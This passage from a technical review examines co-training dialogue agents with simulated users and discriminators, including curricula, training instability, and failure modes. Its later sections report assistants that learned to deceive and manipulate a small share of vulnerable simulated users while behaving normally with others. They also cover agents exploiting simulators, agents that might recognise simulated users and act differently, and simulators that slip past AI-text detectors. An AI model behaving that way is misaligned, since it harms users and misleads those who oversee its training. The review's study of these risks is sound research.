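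The penalty doesn't necessarily cancel the curriculum. If the simulator's reward is the failure rate plus $\tau$ times the discriminator's log-odds, then with $\tau = 0.5$ the two terms balance at the intended 21% share. At that share, the confused customer's failure rate is 0.45 higher and its log-odds are 0.90 lower, which $\tau$ reduces to 0.45. A trainer could get the intended mix from an ordinary discriminator by choosing $\tau$ well.

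The same reward also changes how customers behave. Suppose the simulator can decide in each conversation whether the customer gives up, and gets a reward of 1 for every failure. Maximising this reward with the same realism term makes each failed conversation $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as common relative to successful ones. The agent now fails with 28% of cooperative customers instead of 5%, and with 88% of confused ones instead of 50%. These rates rise because the simulated customers give up much more easily than real ones, not because the agent has become worse.

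The solution is to give the discriminator the customer's type and train it on equal numbers of real and simulated conversations *within each type*. Then, if simulated confused customers behave realistically, even the best discriminator can do no better than chance, however often they appear. If they give up too easily, as in the example, the discriminator can be right at least 69% of the time. Without this balance, the discriminator could still learn that confused customers are more often simulated.

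In this arrangement, the curriculum decides which users appear and is rewarded for useful difficulty, while the simulator plays the user it is given and is rewarded only for realism. Making the agent fail therefore doesn't increase the simulator's reward. The UserLM-2.0 discriminator already suits a curriculum over goals, because Gul and colleagues pair one real with one simulated conversation for each goal and show the discriminator the goal. A trainer could choose more goals that are difficult for the agent without making the simulator look less realistic.

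User types are harder to define than goals. If the shop labels customers as confused after reading the whole conversation, the label may reflect confusion the agent caused. The type should describe the customer as they were when the conversation started. If types are too broad, easy and difficult customers are mixed together, and the curriculum can't favour the difficult ones. If types are too narrow, the discriminator gets too few examples of each, since 10,000 real conversations divided among 120 types average only 83 per type. *MIMESIS* shows one possible level of detail, training its simulator with 13 categories of realistic behaviour and a neutral condition.

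Rare types are also where the simulator is likely to be least accurate. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove that the difference between a given agent's real and simulated total reward is at most

$$R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a turn, $H$ is the number of turns and $\delta_i$ is the simulator's average error at turn $i$. Suppose that this error is 0.01 for cooperative customers and 0.05 for confused ones at every turn. Raising the confused share from 10% to 21% then raises the limit by about a third. A curriculum can therefore give the agent more practice with the customers it most needs to understand and, at the same time, more wrong lessons about them.

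The shop should also keep the practice mix out of its evaluation. The same agent fails 14.7% of the time on that mix, where 21% of customers are confused, compared with 9.5% on the real mix. To forecast the agent's performance, the shop needs to test it on each customer type separately and weight the results by each type's share of real customers.

### Agents and simulators that learn together

In an early experiment in joint training, *Iterative Policy Learning in End-to-End Trainable Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models* (Liu and Lane, 2017) trained an agent and a simulated user to look for restaurants. Both networks first learned from the DSTC2 telephone conversations, then practised with each other. They shared a reward for progress on the task, which gave the simulated user a reason to become easier for the agent. Liu and Lane updated one network for 100 conversations while the other stayed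 fixed, then switched, so that neither had to adapt to a partner that was changing at the same time.

In simulated conversations, the success rate was 35.3% after supervised training, 50.6% when only the agent was then trained with reinforcement learning, and 64.7% when the simulated user was too. Joint training may have produced a better agent, but the last 14 points could also come from the simulated user learning to express itself in ways that this agent understood. Liu and Lane knew that the agent and user might exploit the game together, and kept the user's choices random during tests to make this harder. But after the initial training on recordings, no discriminator or other realism reward kept the user close to real callers. *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (2022) also rewards both the agent and the simulated user for success.

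GenEnv does favour difficulty, but its simulator writes tasks instead of playing a user. In each round, it writes a batch of variations on a task, such as a request that requires calls to particular software tools, along with a way of checking the answer. After the agent attempts them, the trainer fine-tunes the simulator only on batches where the agent's success rate was between 40 and 60%, giving more weight to those closer to 50%. In effect, the simulator learns to write more tasks like those that happened to be at the right difficulty.

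The agent and the simulator both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The agent's success rate on simulated tasks began at 13.8% and stayed between about 40 and 60% for most of training. Meanwhile, the average length of the required answers grew from 137 to 204 tokens, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that the tasks were getting harder. Length is a crude measure of difficulty, since a model can make an answer longer without making it harder to find.

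Across five benchmarks, the agent's average score was 53.6, compared with 33.0 for the untrained model. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, its score rose from 14.2 to 54.5. These gains include any benefit of training that doesn't depend on the tasks' difficulty. A fairer test of the curriculum compared GenEnv with a simulator that kept writing new tasks but never trained on the agent's results, and GenEnv outperformed it by 12.3%. GenEnv also scored 0.458 on a validation set, compared with 0.438 for an agent trained on about 3.3 times as much synthetic data, which the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance.

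Measuring difficulty takes many attempts. Suppose the agent succeeds at one kind of task 50% of the time and at another 80% of the time. With eight attempts at each, there is a 27% chance that the second kind's measured success rate will be at least as close to 50% as the first's. Guo and colleagues prove that the risk of a wrong ranking shrinks exponentially as attempts increase, but guaranteeing a risk below 5% in this example takes about 220 attempts at each kind under their formula. Far fewer are probably enough in practice, because such bounds are usually loose.

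GenEnv has no learned discriminator. A penalty keeps the simulator from moving too far from its initial version, which limits how strange the tasks can become. But the penalty compares the simulator with a language model, not with requests from real people, so it would preserve any unrealistic patterns in the initial model's tasks.

### Choosing the user without training the user

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SEAD*, apply a curriculum to conversations and keep it separate from the simulated user's behaviour. The researchers, from the Chinese company Meituan, trained an agent to call restaurant owners and persuade them to join a promotion. A profile controller chooses the owner's starting levels of cooperation, emotion and trust from 120 combinations. It also adds habits extracted from more than 100,000 real conversations, such as asking whether the caller is an AI. A language model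 then plays the owner, updating the three levels during the call and eventually agreeing or refusing.

Only the agent's parameters change during training. After each round, the controller calculates how often the agent succeeded with each combination and chooses combinations with probability proportional to

$$1 - |c - 0.5|$$

where $c$ is the completion rate. This is a gentle preference, because a combination in which the agent always fails still appears half as often as an ideal one. The formula also ignores how common each kind of owner is in reality. Applied to the shop's two types, it would make 65% of simulated customers confused. Multiplying by the real shares first would give 17%.

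The trained agent, a model with 14 billion parameters, completed 52.0% of simulated calls, compared with 44.2% for a prompted GPT-4o. The abstract's improvement of 17.6% is the relative difference between these rates. Dai and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed:

| Training | Calls completed |
|---|---|
| None | 38.7% |
| Agent and simulated owner trained against each other | 35.2% |
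| Agent only, without the profile controller | 47.7% |
| Agent only, with structured profiles but no adjustment for difficulty | 50.2% |
| Agent only, with profiles adjusted for difficulty | 52.0% |

Training the simulated owner as an opponent left the agent worse than no training. The owner scored 3.3 out of 5 for humanness, compared with 4.7 in the full system. According to Dai and colleagues, a trained owner pushes the success rate towards 50% by accepting or refusing regardless of what the agent says. Such an owner is the random customer from the earlier table, which earns full reward when the target is 50%. In the full system, the controller can reach the target only by choosing a starting state, so the outcome still depends on how the agent handles the call.

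The evidence for the adaptive curriculum is much weaker. Most of the gain came from training the agent with a fixed simulated owner, and adjusting the profiles for difficulty added only 1.8 points. Dai and colleagues use about 1,000 calls to compare costs. If each completion rate comes from a similar number, chance alone could easily produce that difference. All the completion rates come from simulated calls, so the agent may have an advantage over prompted models because it has adapted to the simulated owner's quirks.

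SEAD has no learned discriminator either. GPT-5.1 rated how human the simulated owners seemed, using human-annotated examples, but its ratings were not a training reward. The simulated owner stays fixed during training, so its behaviour can't become less realistic or improve. The controller could still make the population less realistic by favouring kinds of owner that the company rarely calls.

### All three parts at once

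No published conversational system appears to train an agent, a simulator and a discriminator together so that the simulator learns to fool the discriminator while the agent learns from the simulator. Several systems have most of these parts.

Su and colleagues' cinema-booking system is the closest among conversational systems. Its agent, simulated user and discriminator all kept learning, but the discriminator only filtered the agent's practice and never rewarded the simulated user for realism.

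In one experiment, Su and colleagues made the tasks harder over time. After epoch 50, they added more complicated goals and new actions every 20 epochs, until the agent faced the full task at about epoch 130. The agent with the discriminator learned faster than the others, including one that had five times as much practice with the simulated user. However, the researchers set the schedule in advance, so the tasks got harder whether or not the agent was ready.

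*Switch-based Active Deep Dyna-Q* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2018) extended the same family of systems by steering simulated practice towards situations the agent had not explored. It also added a component that chooses between real and simulated experience. Targeting unexplored situations differs from targeting difficult ones, since a situation can be new to the agent and still be easy.

In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, the simulated client becomes more challenging as the coach improves, showing more resistance, stronger emotion and greater ambivalence about change. This added resistance is useful practice only if real clients resist in similar ways, which a discriminator with access to the client's type could check.

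Outside conversation, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Training for Online Recommendation* (2019) combines all three parts. An agent recommends a list of items, a user model chooses which to click, and a discriminator compares the resulting sequences with real ones. The paper uses this setup to make the user model less biased and the recommendations better, rather than to find users the agent can't yet serve. Clicks are also much easier to simulate than conversation, because the user only chooses from a list.

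The missing experiment could combine existing parts: a controller like SEAD's to choose the users, a discriminator like UserLM-2.0's to compare real and simulated users with the same goal or type, and an agent that learns from the conversations. The most informative baseline would be the same system with users drawn in their real proportions, because SEAD's gain was small and it is unclear whether choosing users by difficulty is worth the effort.

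## How co-training goes wrong

Researchers found most failures of co-training in work on robots and image generators. In dialogue simulators trained against a discriminator, the best-supported failure is that the discriminator relies on irrelevant clues, followed by unstable training. The evidence on agents that exploit or manipulate simulated users comes from simulators trained in other ways. Most of the risks to people outside the training loop are inferences rather than findings.

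### Irrelevant clues

A discriminator can use any difference between real and simulated behaviour, whether or not the difference matters. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) studied this with simulated robot arms that learned from camera images. The robot had to lift a red block, and the discriminator compared its attempts with 100 human demonstrations. Standard GAIL learned this task reasonably well, but it failed when the researchers added two blocks that the robot could ignore. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks stood at the start of each demonstration, so it could recognise a demonstration without considering the lifting. A version of GAIL did much better when the robot's attempts started from the same 100 arrangements, which removed this clue.

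Such shortcuts become more of a problem as training succeeds. At first, both the robot's clumsiness and the position of the blocks distinguish its attempts from the demonstrations. As the robot becomes less clumsy, the positions become the main remaining difference, so the discriminator relies on them more and the reward depends less on how well the robot lifts.

The clearest example in an adversarially trained dialogue simulator is the assistant's style, which Gul and colleagues' discriminator used to identify simulated conversations. The simulator can't change this style, just as the robot can't change where the blocks start, but it can change the length of its messages and the number of typing errors. If the discriminator relies on length, the simulator at least learns how long real messages are. However, a discriminator that is never updated is easy to exploit, and the simulator exploited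 the fixed one within 75 steps.

A shop could easily create other clues of this kind by accident. Its chat logs might come from December and its simulated goals from July, so that only real customers mention Christmas. Or it might stop simulated conversations after six messages but keep real ones at full length. These examples are hypothetical, but a developer can check for such clues with little compute by training a small classifier on one suspicious feature at a time.

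Hiding the clue, as Gul and colleagues did, also hides useful evidence. Żołna and colleagues instead let the discriminator see everything and penalise it for using the clue. They collect two *constraining sets*, one from the demonstrations and one from the robot, that differ only in irrelevant ways. The discriminator then maximises

$$G(\text{real},\text{simulated}) - \mathbf{1}[\text{acc} \ge \tfrac12]\; G(C_{\text{real}},C_{\text{simulated}})$$

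where $G$ is the usual GAN objective, $C_{\text{real}}$ and $C_{\text{simulated}}$ are the constraining sets, and acc is the discriminator's accuracy on them. The second term applies only while that accuracy is at least 50%, and it trains the discriminator to stop telling the two sets apart. For the robots, the first ten images of each attempt were enough, because the arm has barely moved by then. With the extra blocks present, the method earned a reward of about 180 out of 200, compared with about 30 for the best comparable version of GAIL.

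For a conversation, the shop could build two sets from the same real opening messages, one with the logged agent's replies and one with the current agent's, so that the sets differ only in the agent. If the penalty worked as well as it did for robots, the discriminator could read both sides of the conversation without relying on the agent's style. This is untested in dialogue, and it would remove only the differences that the shop thought to include. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) proposes a more general penalty, meant to keep the discriminator from using features that don't generalise beyond the training data.

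### A corpus that is too small or not entirely human

A discriminator trained on few recordings can memorise them. Żołna and colleagues tested for this with 25 human demonstrations that their discriminator had never seen. It scored its training demonstrations close to 1 and the new ones below 0.5, so it classified unfamiliar human behaviour as the robot's. Dockes suspected that her dialogue discriminator had also partly memorised its recordings. A simulator trained against such a discriminator earns a high reward only by reproducing conversations from the corpus, which makes the simulator less varied and may expose what people wrote.

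Overfitting in the discriminator is easy to detect by scoring real conversations it hasn't trained on, but it is harder to fix. Żołna and colleagues randomly changed the brightness, cropping and rotation of their images. Without these changes, their method's reward fell from about 180 to about 10 on the task with extra blocks. Text has no equally safe distortion. Correcting a typing error may remove what made a message look human, and paraphrasing the message with a language model would put machine-written text among the real examples.

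The data from real users may already contain some machine-written text. On average, the Pangram detector classified only 85% of the text from WildChat's users as human-written. The other 15% probably includes mistakes by the detector, but some users may have pasted in text from a chatbot, and some may have been programs. If all 15% were machine-written, a simulator that fooled the best possible discriminator would also write like a machine 15% of the time. That would be realistic if people had pasted the text, but not if programs had sent it. Gul and colleagues removed conversations that followed a template, which probably excludes some of the programs. Removing everything a detector flags would go too far, because it would also exclude people who write formally.

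### Going round in circles

Even with a good corpus and the right features, the simulator and discriminator may never settle down. The simplest example is the game

$$\min_x \max_y \; xy$$

Let $x$ be how much politer simulated customers are than real ones, and $y$ the discriminator's penalty for politeness. The simulator changes $x$ to make the product $xy$ smaller, and the discriminator changes $y$ to make it larger. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, where simulated customers are as polite as real ones and politeness carries no penalty.

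If both take a step of size $\eta$ at the same moment, then

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t$$

Squaring and adding the two equations shows that $x^2 + y^2$ grows by a factor of $1+\eta^2$ at every step. If training starts at $(1, 0)$ with $\eta = 0.1$, the distance from equilibrium grows from 1 to $1.01^{50} \approx 1.64$ after 100 steps.

This happens because the penalty lags behind the behaviour. The penalty grows as long as simulated customers are too polite, so it is largest when they reach the right level of politeness. They therefore overshoot, and the penalty starts to fall only once they are ruder than real customers. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) describes the same overshoot in a minimal GAN with one parameter in each network.

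Small changes to the updates make a large difference:

| Updates | Distance from equilibrium after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Both at once | 1.64 |
| Taking turns | 1.02 |
| Both at once, looking one step ahead | 0.61 |
| Both at once, with a penalty of $y^2/2$ on the discriminator | 0.008 |

When the two take turns, the discriminator responds to the simulator's new position instead of its old one. The distance then stays between 0.98 and 1.03 indefinitely, and the pair completes a circle about every 63 steps. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) proves that the average of all the positions approaches the equilibrium, even though the positions themselves never do. According to *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (2018), taking turns also converges if each update partly reverses the previous one.

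Looking ahead means computing where both players would be after an ordinary step, then updating them from their current position with the gradients at that future position. Gidel and colleagues show that each such update multiplies the squared distance by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, which is 0.9901 here.

The penalty in the last row damps the discriminator's update, changing it to $y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta(x_t - y_t)$, so $y$ shrinks when there is little left to correct. For larger networks, Mescheder and colleagues penalise how sharply the discriminator's output changes around real examples. They prove that training then converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and takes small enough steps. In their image experiments, training was stable with the penalty but quickly led to mode collapse without it.

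It is unclear how much of this carries over to dialogue. In the $xy$ game, damping is the same as penalising large weights in the discriminator, which Dockes tried without success. Her simulator started far from any equilibrium and learned from noisy policy gradients, which the game leaves out. She observed unstable training, so the problem is real, but a developer can't use the game to predict which remedy will work.

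Zhu and colleagues blame policy gradients for much of the instability in earlier work and use DPO instead. In each round, their simulator learns from a fixed set of preferences while staying close to the previous round's simulator. Using DPO avoids the noise of policy gradients, but staying close to the previous simulator isn't damping in the sense above. It limits the size of each step but doesn't stop the circling. In the $xy$ game, minimising $x y_t$ plus a penalty of $(x-x_t)^2/(2\eta)$ for moving away from the previous position gives $x = x_t - \eta y_t$, which is the ordinary gradient step.

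Their results over three rounds are nevertheless encouraging. The table shows the variety of the simulated users' vocabulary (unique words divided by total words), which fine-tuning had reduced. It also shows how well a new discriminator could tell simulated from real users after five and ten turns, measured as a correlation that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

| Simulator | Vocabulary variety | Detection after 5 turns | Detection after 10 turns |
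|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 0.382 | 0.647 | 0.801 |
| Round 1 | 0.471 | 0.406 | 0.583 |
| Round 2 | 0.439 | 0.347 | 0.513 |
| Round 3 | 0.461 | 0.280 | 0.339 |
| Real users | 0.499 | n/a | n/a |

Zhu and colleagues' simulator became harder to detect in every round, even though they trained each discriminator on the output of the simulator it was testing. UserLM-2.0 instead became easier for a fresh discriminator to detect. The difference could come from the task rewards in UserLM-2.0, from DPO, or from the discriminators, which in Zhu and colleagues' tests learned from only 1,600 conversations. Vocabulary variety rose, fell and rose again, and Zhu and colleagues take such uneven progress as a sign that the training settings need careful tuning.

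### Forgetting old tricks

Circling is more likely when the discriminator forgets what it learned earlier. Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, describe a GAN trained to reproduce points in eight clusters arranged in a ring. The generator produced only one cluster at a time. When the discriminator learned to reject that cluster, the generator moved to another, and it eventually returned to the first, which the discriminator no longer rejected. Liang and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill while learning a new one. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, add that how much the discriminator forgets depends on how much the generator's output changes from one stage to the next.

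The usual remedy is to keep training the discriminator on old fakes. *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* (2016) describes a network that made synthetic images look more realistic but could reintroduce flaws its discriminator had forgotten. The discriminator was therefore trained on batches in which half the fakes were new and half came from a store of older ones, much as UserLM-2.0's is.

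Liang and colleagues found a way to do without the store. They add a penalty to the discriminator's training,

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i S_i\,(\theta_i - \bar\theta_i)^2$$

where $\theta_i$ is a parameter, $\bar\theta_i$ is a weighted average of its earlier values, and $S_i$ measures how important it was for recognising earlier fakes. The strength of the penalty is $\lambda$. Parameters that mattered before become hard to change, while the rest are free to learn new tricks. Older stages gradually count for less, because a discriminator's first attempts are usually poor and not worth preserving. The penalty improved both generated images and generated captions. For conversations, storing old text is cheap, so the main attraction would be that every simulated conversation in a batch could be a new one.

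Nobody has clearly shown this kind of forgetting in a dialogue simulator. Gul and colleagues looked for cycling and mostly didn't find it, but they were already using old conversations. Zhu and colleagues train each discriminator only on the newest simulator's output, because they want the preferences to reflect its current behaviour. Their three rounds may be too few for earlier behaviours to return. They could check for this by scoring the third simulator's conversations with the first round's discriminator.

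### When the agent learns too

An agent and a simulated user that share a reward for success may develop a private language, a problem known as language drift. Suppose a simulated customer whose goal is to get a replacement happens to write "lid lid", and the agent sends a replacement. Both earn reward, so both become more likely to do the same again, though no real customer would write that. Lewis and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem when they trained negotiating agents in *Deal or No Deal?*. Updating both speakers made their language diverge from human language, so they kept one fixed.

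A discriminator that reads the user's messages should catch "lid lid" quickly, but it doesn't protect against drift on the agent's side, such as an agent that answers in shorthand only this simulated user can interpret. It also won't catch subtler cooperation by the simulated user. Zhu and colleagues warn that rewarding a simulator for task success makes it compliant, and a compliant simulator can still write like a person.

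Their test on MultiWOZ suggests that a realism reward may reduce compliance. The same agent's success rate fell from 98.3% with the fine-tuned simulator to 95.9%, 94.7% and 93.0% after successive rounds of adversarial training. But this test counts a task as successful when the simulated user considers it complete, without checking the agent's answers against the database. The decline could therefore mean that the simulated users had become more demanding or worse at finishing their tasks.

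An agent can also exploit a simulator that isn't learning. Suh, Raj and colleagues trained an assistant with a prompted simulator, and it improved with that simulator but hardly at all with people. The simulator hadn't been trained against a discriminator, but UserLM-2.0 still has habits that set it apart from real users, and an agent could probably exploit those too. Zhu and colleagues found some benefit in combining simulators for testing. Their pool of four came close to the best single simulator on each of two measures, and no single simulator was best on both. The correlation between simulated and real rates of problems across 14 chatbots was 0.80 for the pool and 0.82 for the best simulator, and the divergence from the real mix of problems was 0.152 for the pool and 0.148 for the best simulator. Training an agent with such a pool might help too, but that is an extrapolation from the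 testing results.

Manipulation is a more serious problem, and greater realism won't necessarily prevent it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) trained assistants to earn approval from simulated users, and some of the assistants learned to deceive and manipulate them. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the assistants learned to identify those users and behaved normally with the others. Extra safety training and filtering by a language-model judge sometimes helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. This is an early result from fairly small models, and the simulated users had not been trained against a discriminator.

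The average score would hardly reveal manipulation of a few vulnerable users. If manipulation raised approval from 50% to 95% among 2% of users, overall approval would rise by only 0.9 percentage points. But GRPO would still strongly reinforce it, because GRPO compares the agent's conversations with a vulnerable user only with one another, and the manipulative ones score higher.

A more realistic simulator could make this worse. If some real customers believe any agent that tells them their refund is on its way, an accurate simulator will include such customers, and the agent can practise lying to them. The shop would be safer rewarding the agent for something that doesn't depend on what the customer believes, such as a refund that appears in the shop's records. No such record exists for a mental health chatbot. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that developers could use realistic simulators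 to train systems for engagement instead of users' well-being, or to manipulate vulnerable people.

An agent might also learn to recognise simulated users and behave differently with them. It reads the same messages as a discriminator, and those messages contain clues that build up over a conversation. After one turn, Zhu and colleagues' discriminator did little better than chance on the third-round simulator, with a correlation of 0.055. After ten turns the correlation was 0.339, equivalent to about 67% accuracy on balanced data. An agent trained only with simulated users gains nothing from telling them from real ones, but it could if its developer mixes simulated practice with feedback from real customers. It is not yet known whether any agent has learned to do this with an adversarially trained simulator.

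### Privacy and impersonation

Simulators learn from messages that people often wrote believing nobody else would read them. Gul and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on user logs can lead a model to repeat private information, and call for training methods that protect privacy or for synthetic data that still sounds natural. They don't report how often UserLM-2.0 repeats private information. Adversarial training could add to the risk if the discriminator has memorised its corpus, because verbatim copies would then receive the highest reward. Testing the discriminator on unseen real conversations would therefore be useful for checking privacy risk as well as overfitting.

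Mental health conversations are especially sensitive. Zhu and colleagues used conversations only from people who had agreed to research use, removed names, phone numbers and email addresses with automated scripts, and have not released the transcripts. Such scripts will still miss some stories that would identify someone to a friend. The simulator could also reveal private details it hasn't memorised, because before each conversation it receives a profile of a real user and summaries of that person's earlier sessions.

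A simulator that has a person's messages could also impersonate that person. In the test by Wang and colleagues, people picked the simulated chat reply slightly more often than the real user's. This is limited evidence of impersonation, because the participants were strangers to the users and removing the user's history from the simulator barely changed its humanness scores. The simulator may have learned to sound like a plausible person but not like that particular user. Having a friend or colleague judge the replies would be a harder test. The simulator also learned from a fixed judge, so the result comes from a realism reward, not from co-training.

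Passing as people in general is easier, and adversarial training teaches simulators to do it. UserLM-2.0 was never trained against the detector Pangram, but reinforcement learning still made its output look more human to Pangram, especially when Gul and colleagues left out the rewards for coverage and ending properly. Someone could use the same method to fill a forum with fake customers. However, the fresh discriminators identified both simulators very reliably. A website that had collected examples from a particular simulator could probably still detect it, but one that relied on a general detector would miss much of its output.

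### Copying the corpus too faithfully, or not enough

A simulator rewarded for realism also learns the faults of the users in the corpus. If customers in the logs insult agents who have foreign-sounding names, an accurate simulator will do so too. A developer may need this to test how an agent copes with abuse, but it is harmful if the agent learns to give such customers what they want. Gul and colleagues used only non-toxic conversations, so UserLM-2.0 is probably a poor test of how an agent copes with abuse. Zhu and colleagues had the opposite concern, because prompted simulators played users who were too positive and compliant. They wanted their simulator to show the resistance and distress that expose a chatbot's failures.

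Zhu and colleagues also caution that simulators can perpetuate biases in their data and so disadvantage some demographic groups. The discriminator may also fail to detect that a small group is missing. Suppose that 2% of the shop's customers write in a dialect, and the simulator imitates everyone else perfectly but never produces that dialect. The total variation distance is then 0.02, and even the best discriminator is right only 51% of the time. A trained one might miss the difference, so training would do little to make the simulator produce the dialect. An agent trained with this simulator would get no practice with these customers, and testing on the same simulator would not reveal the problem. To prevent this, the shop could balance the discriminator's data within each group, as it would for customer types, if customers have agreed to let it record their group.
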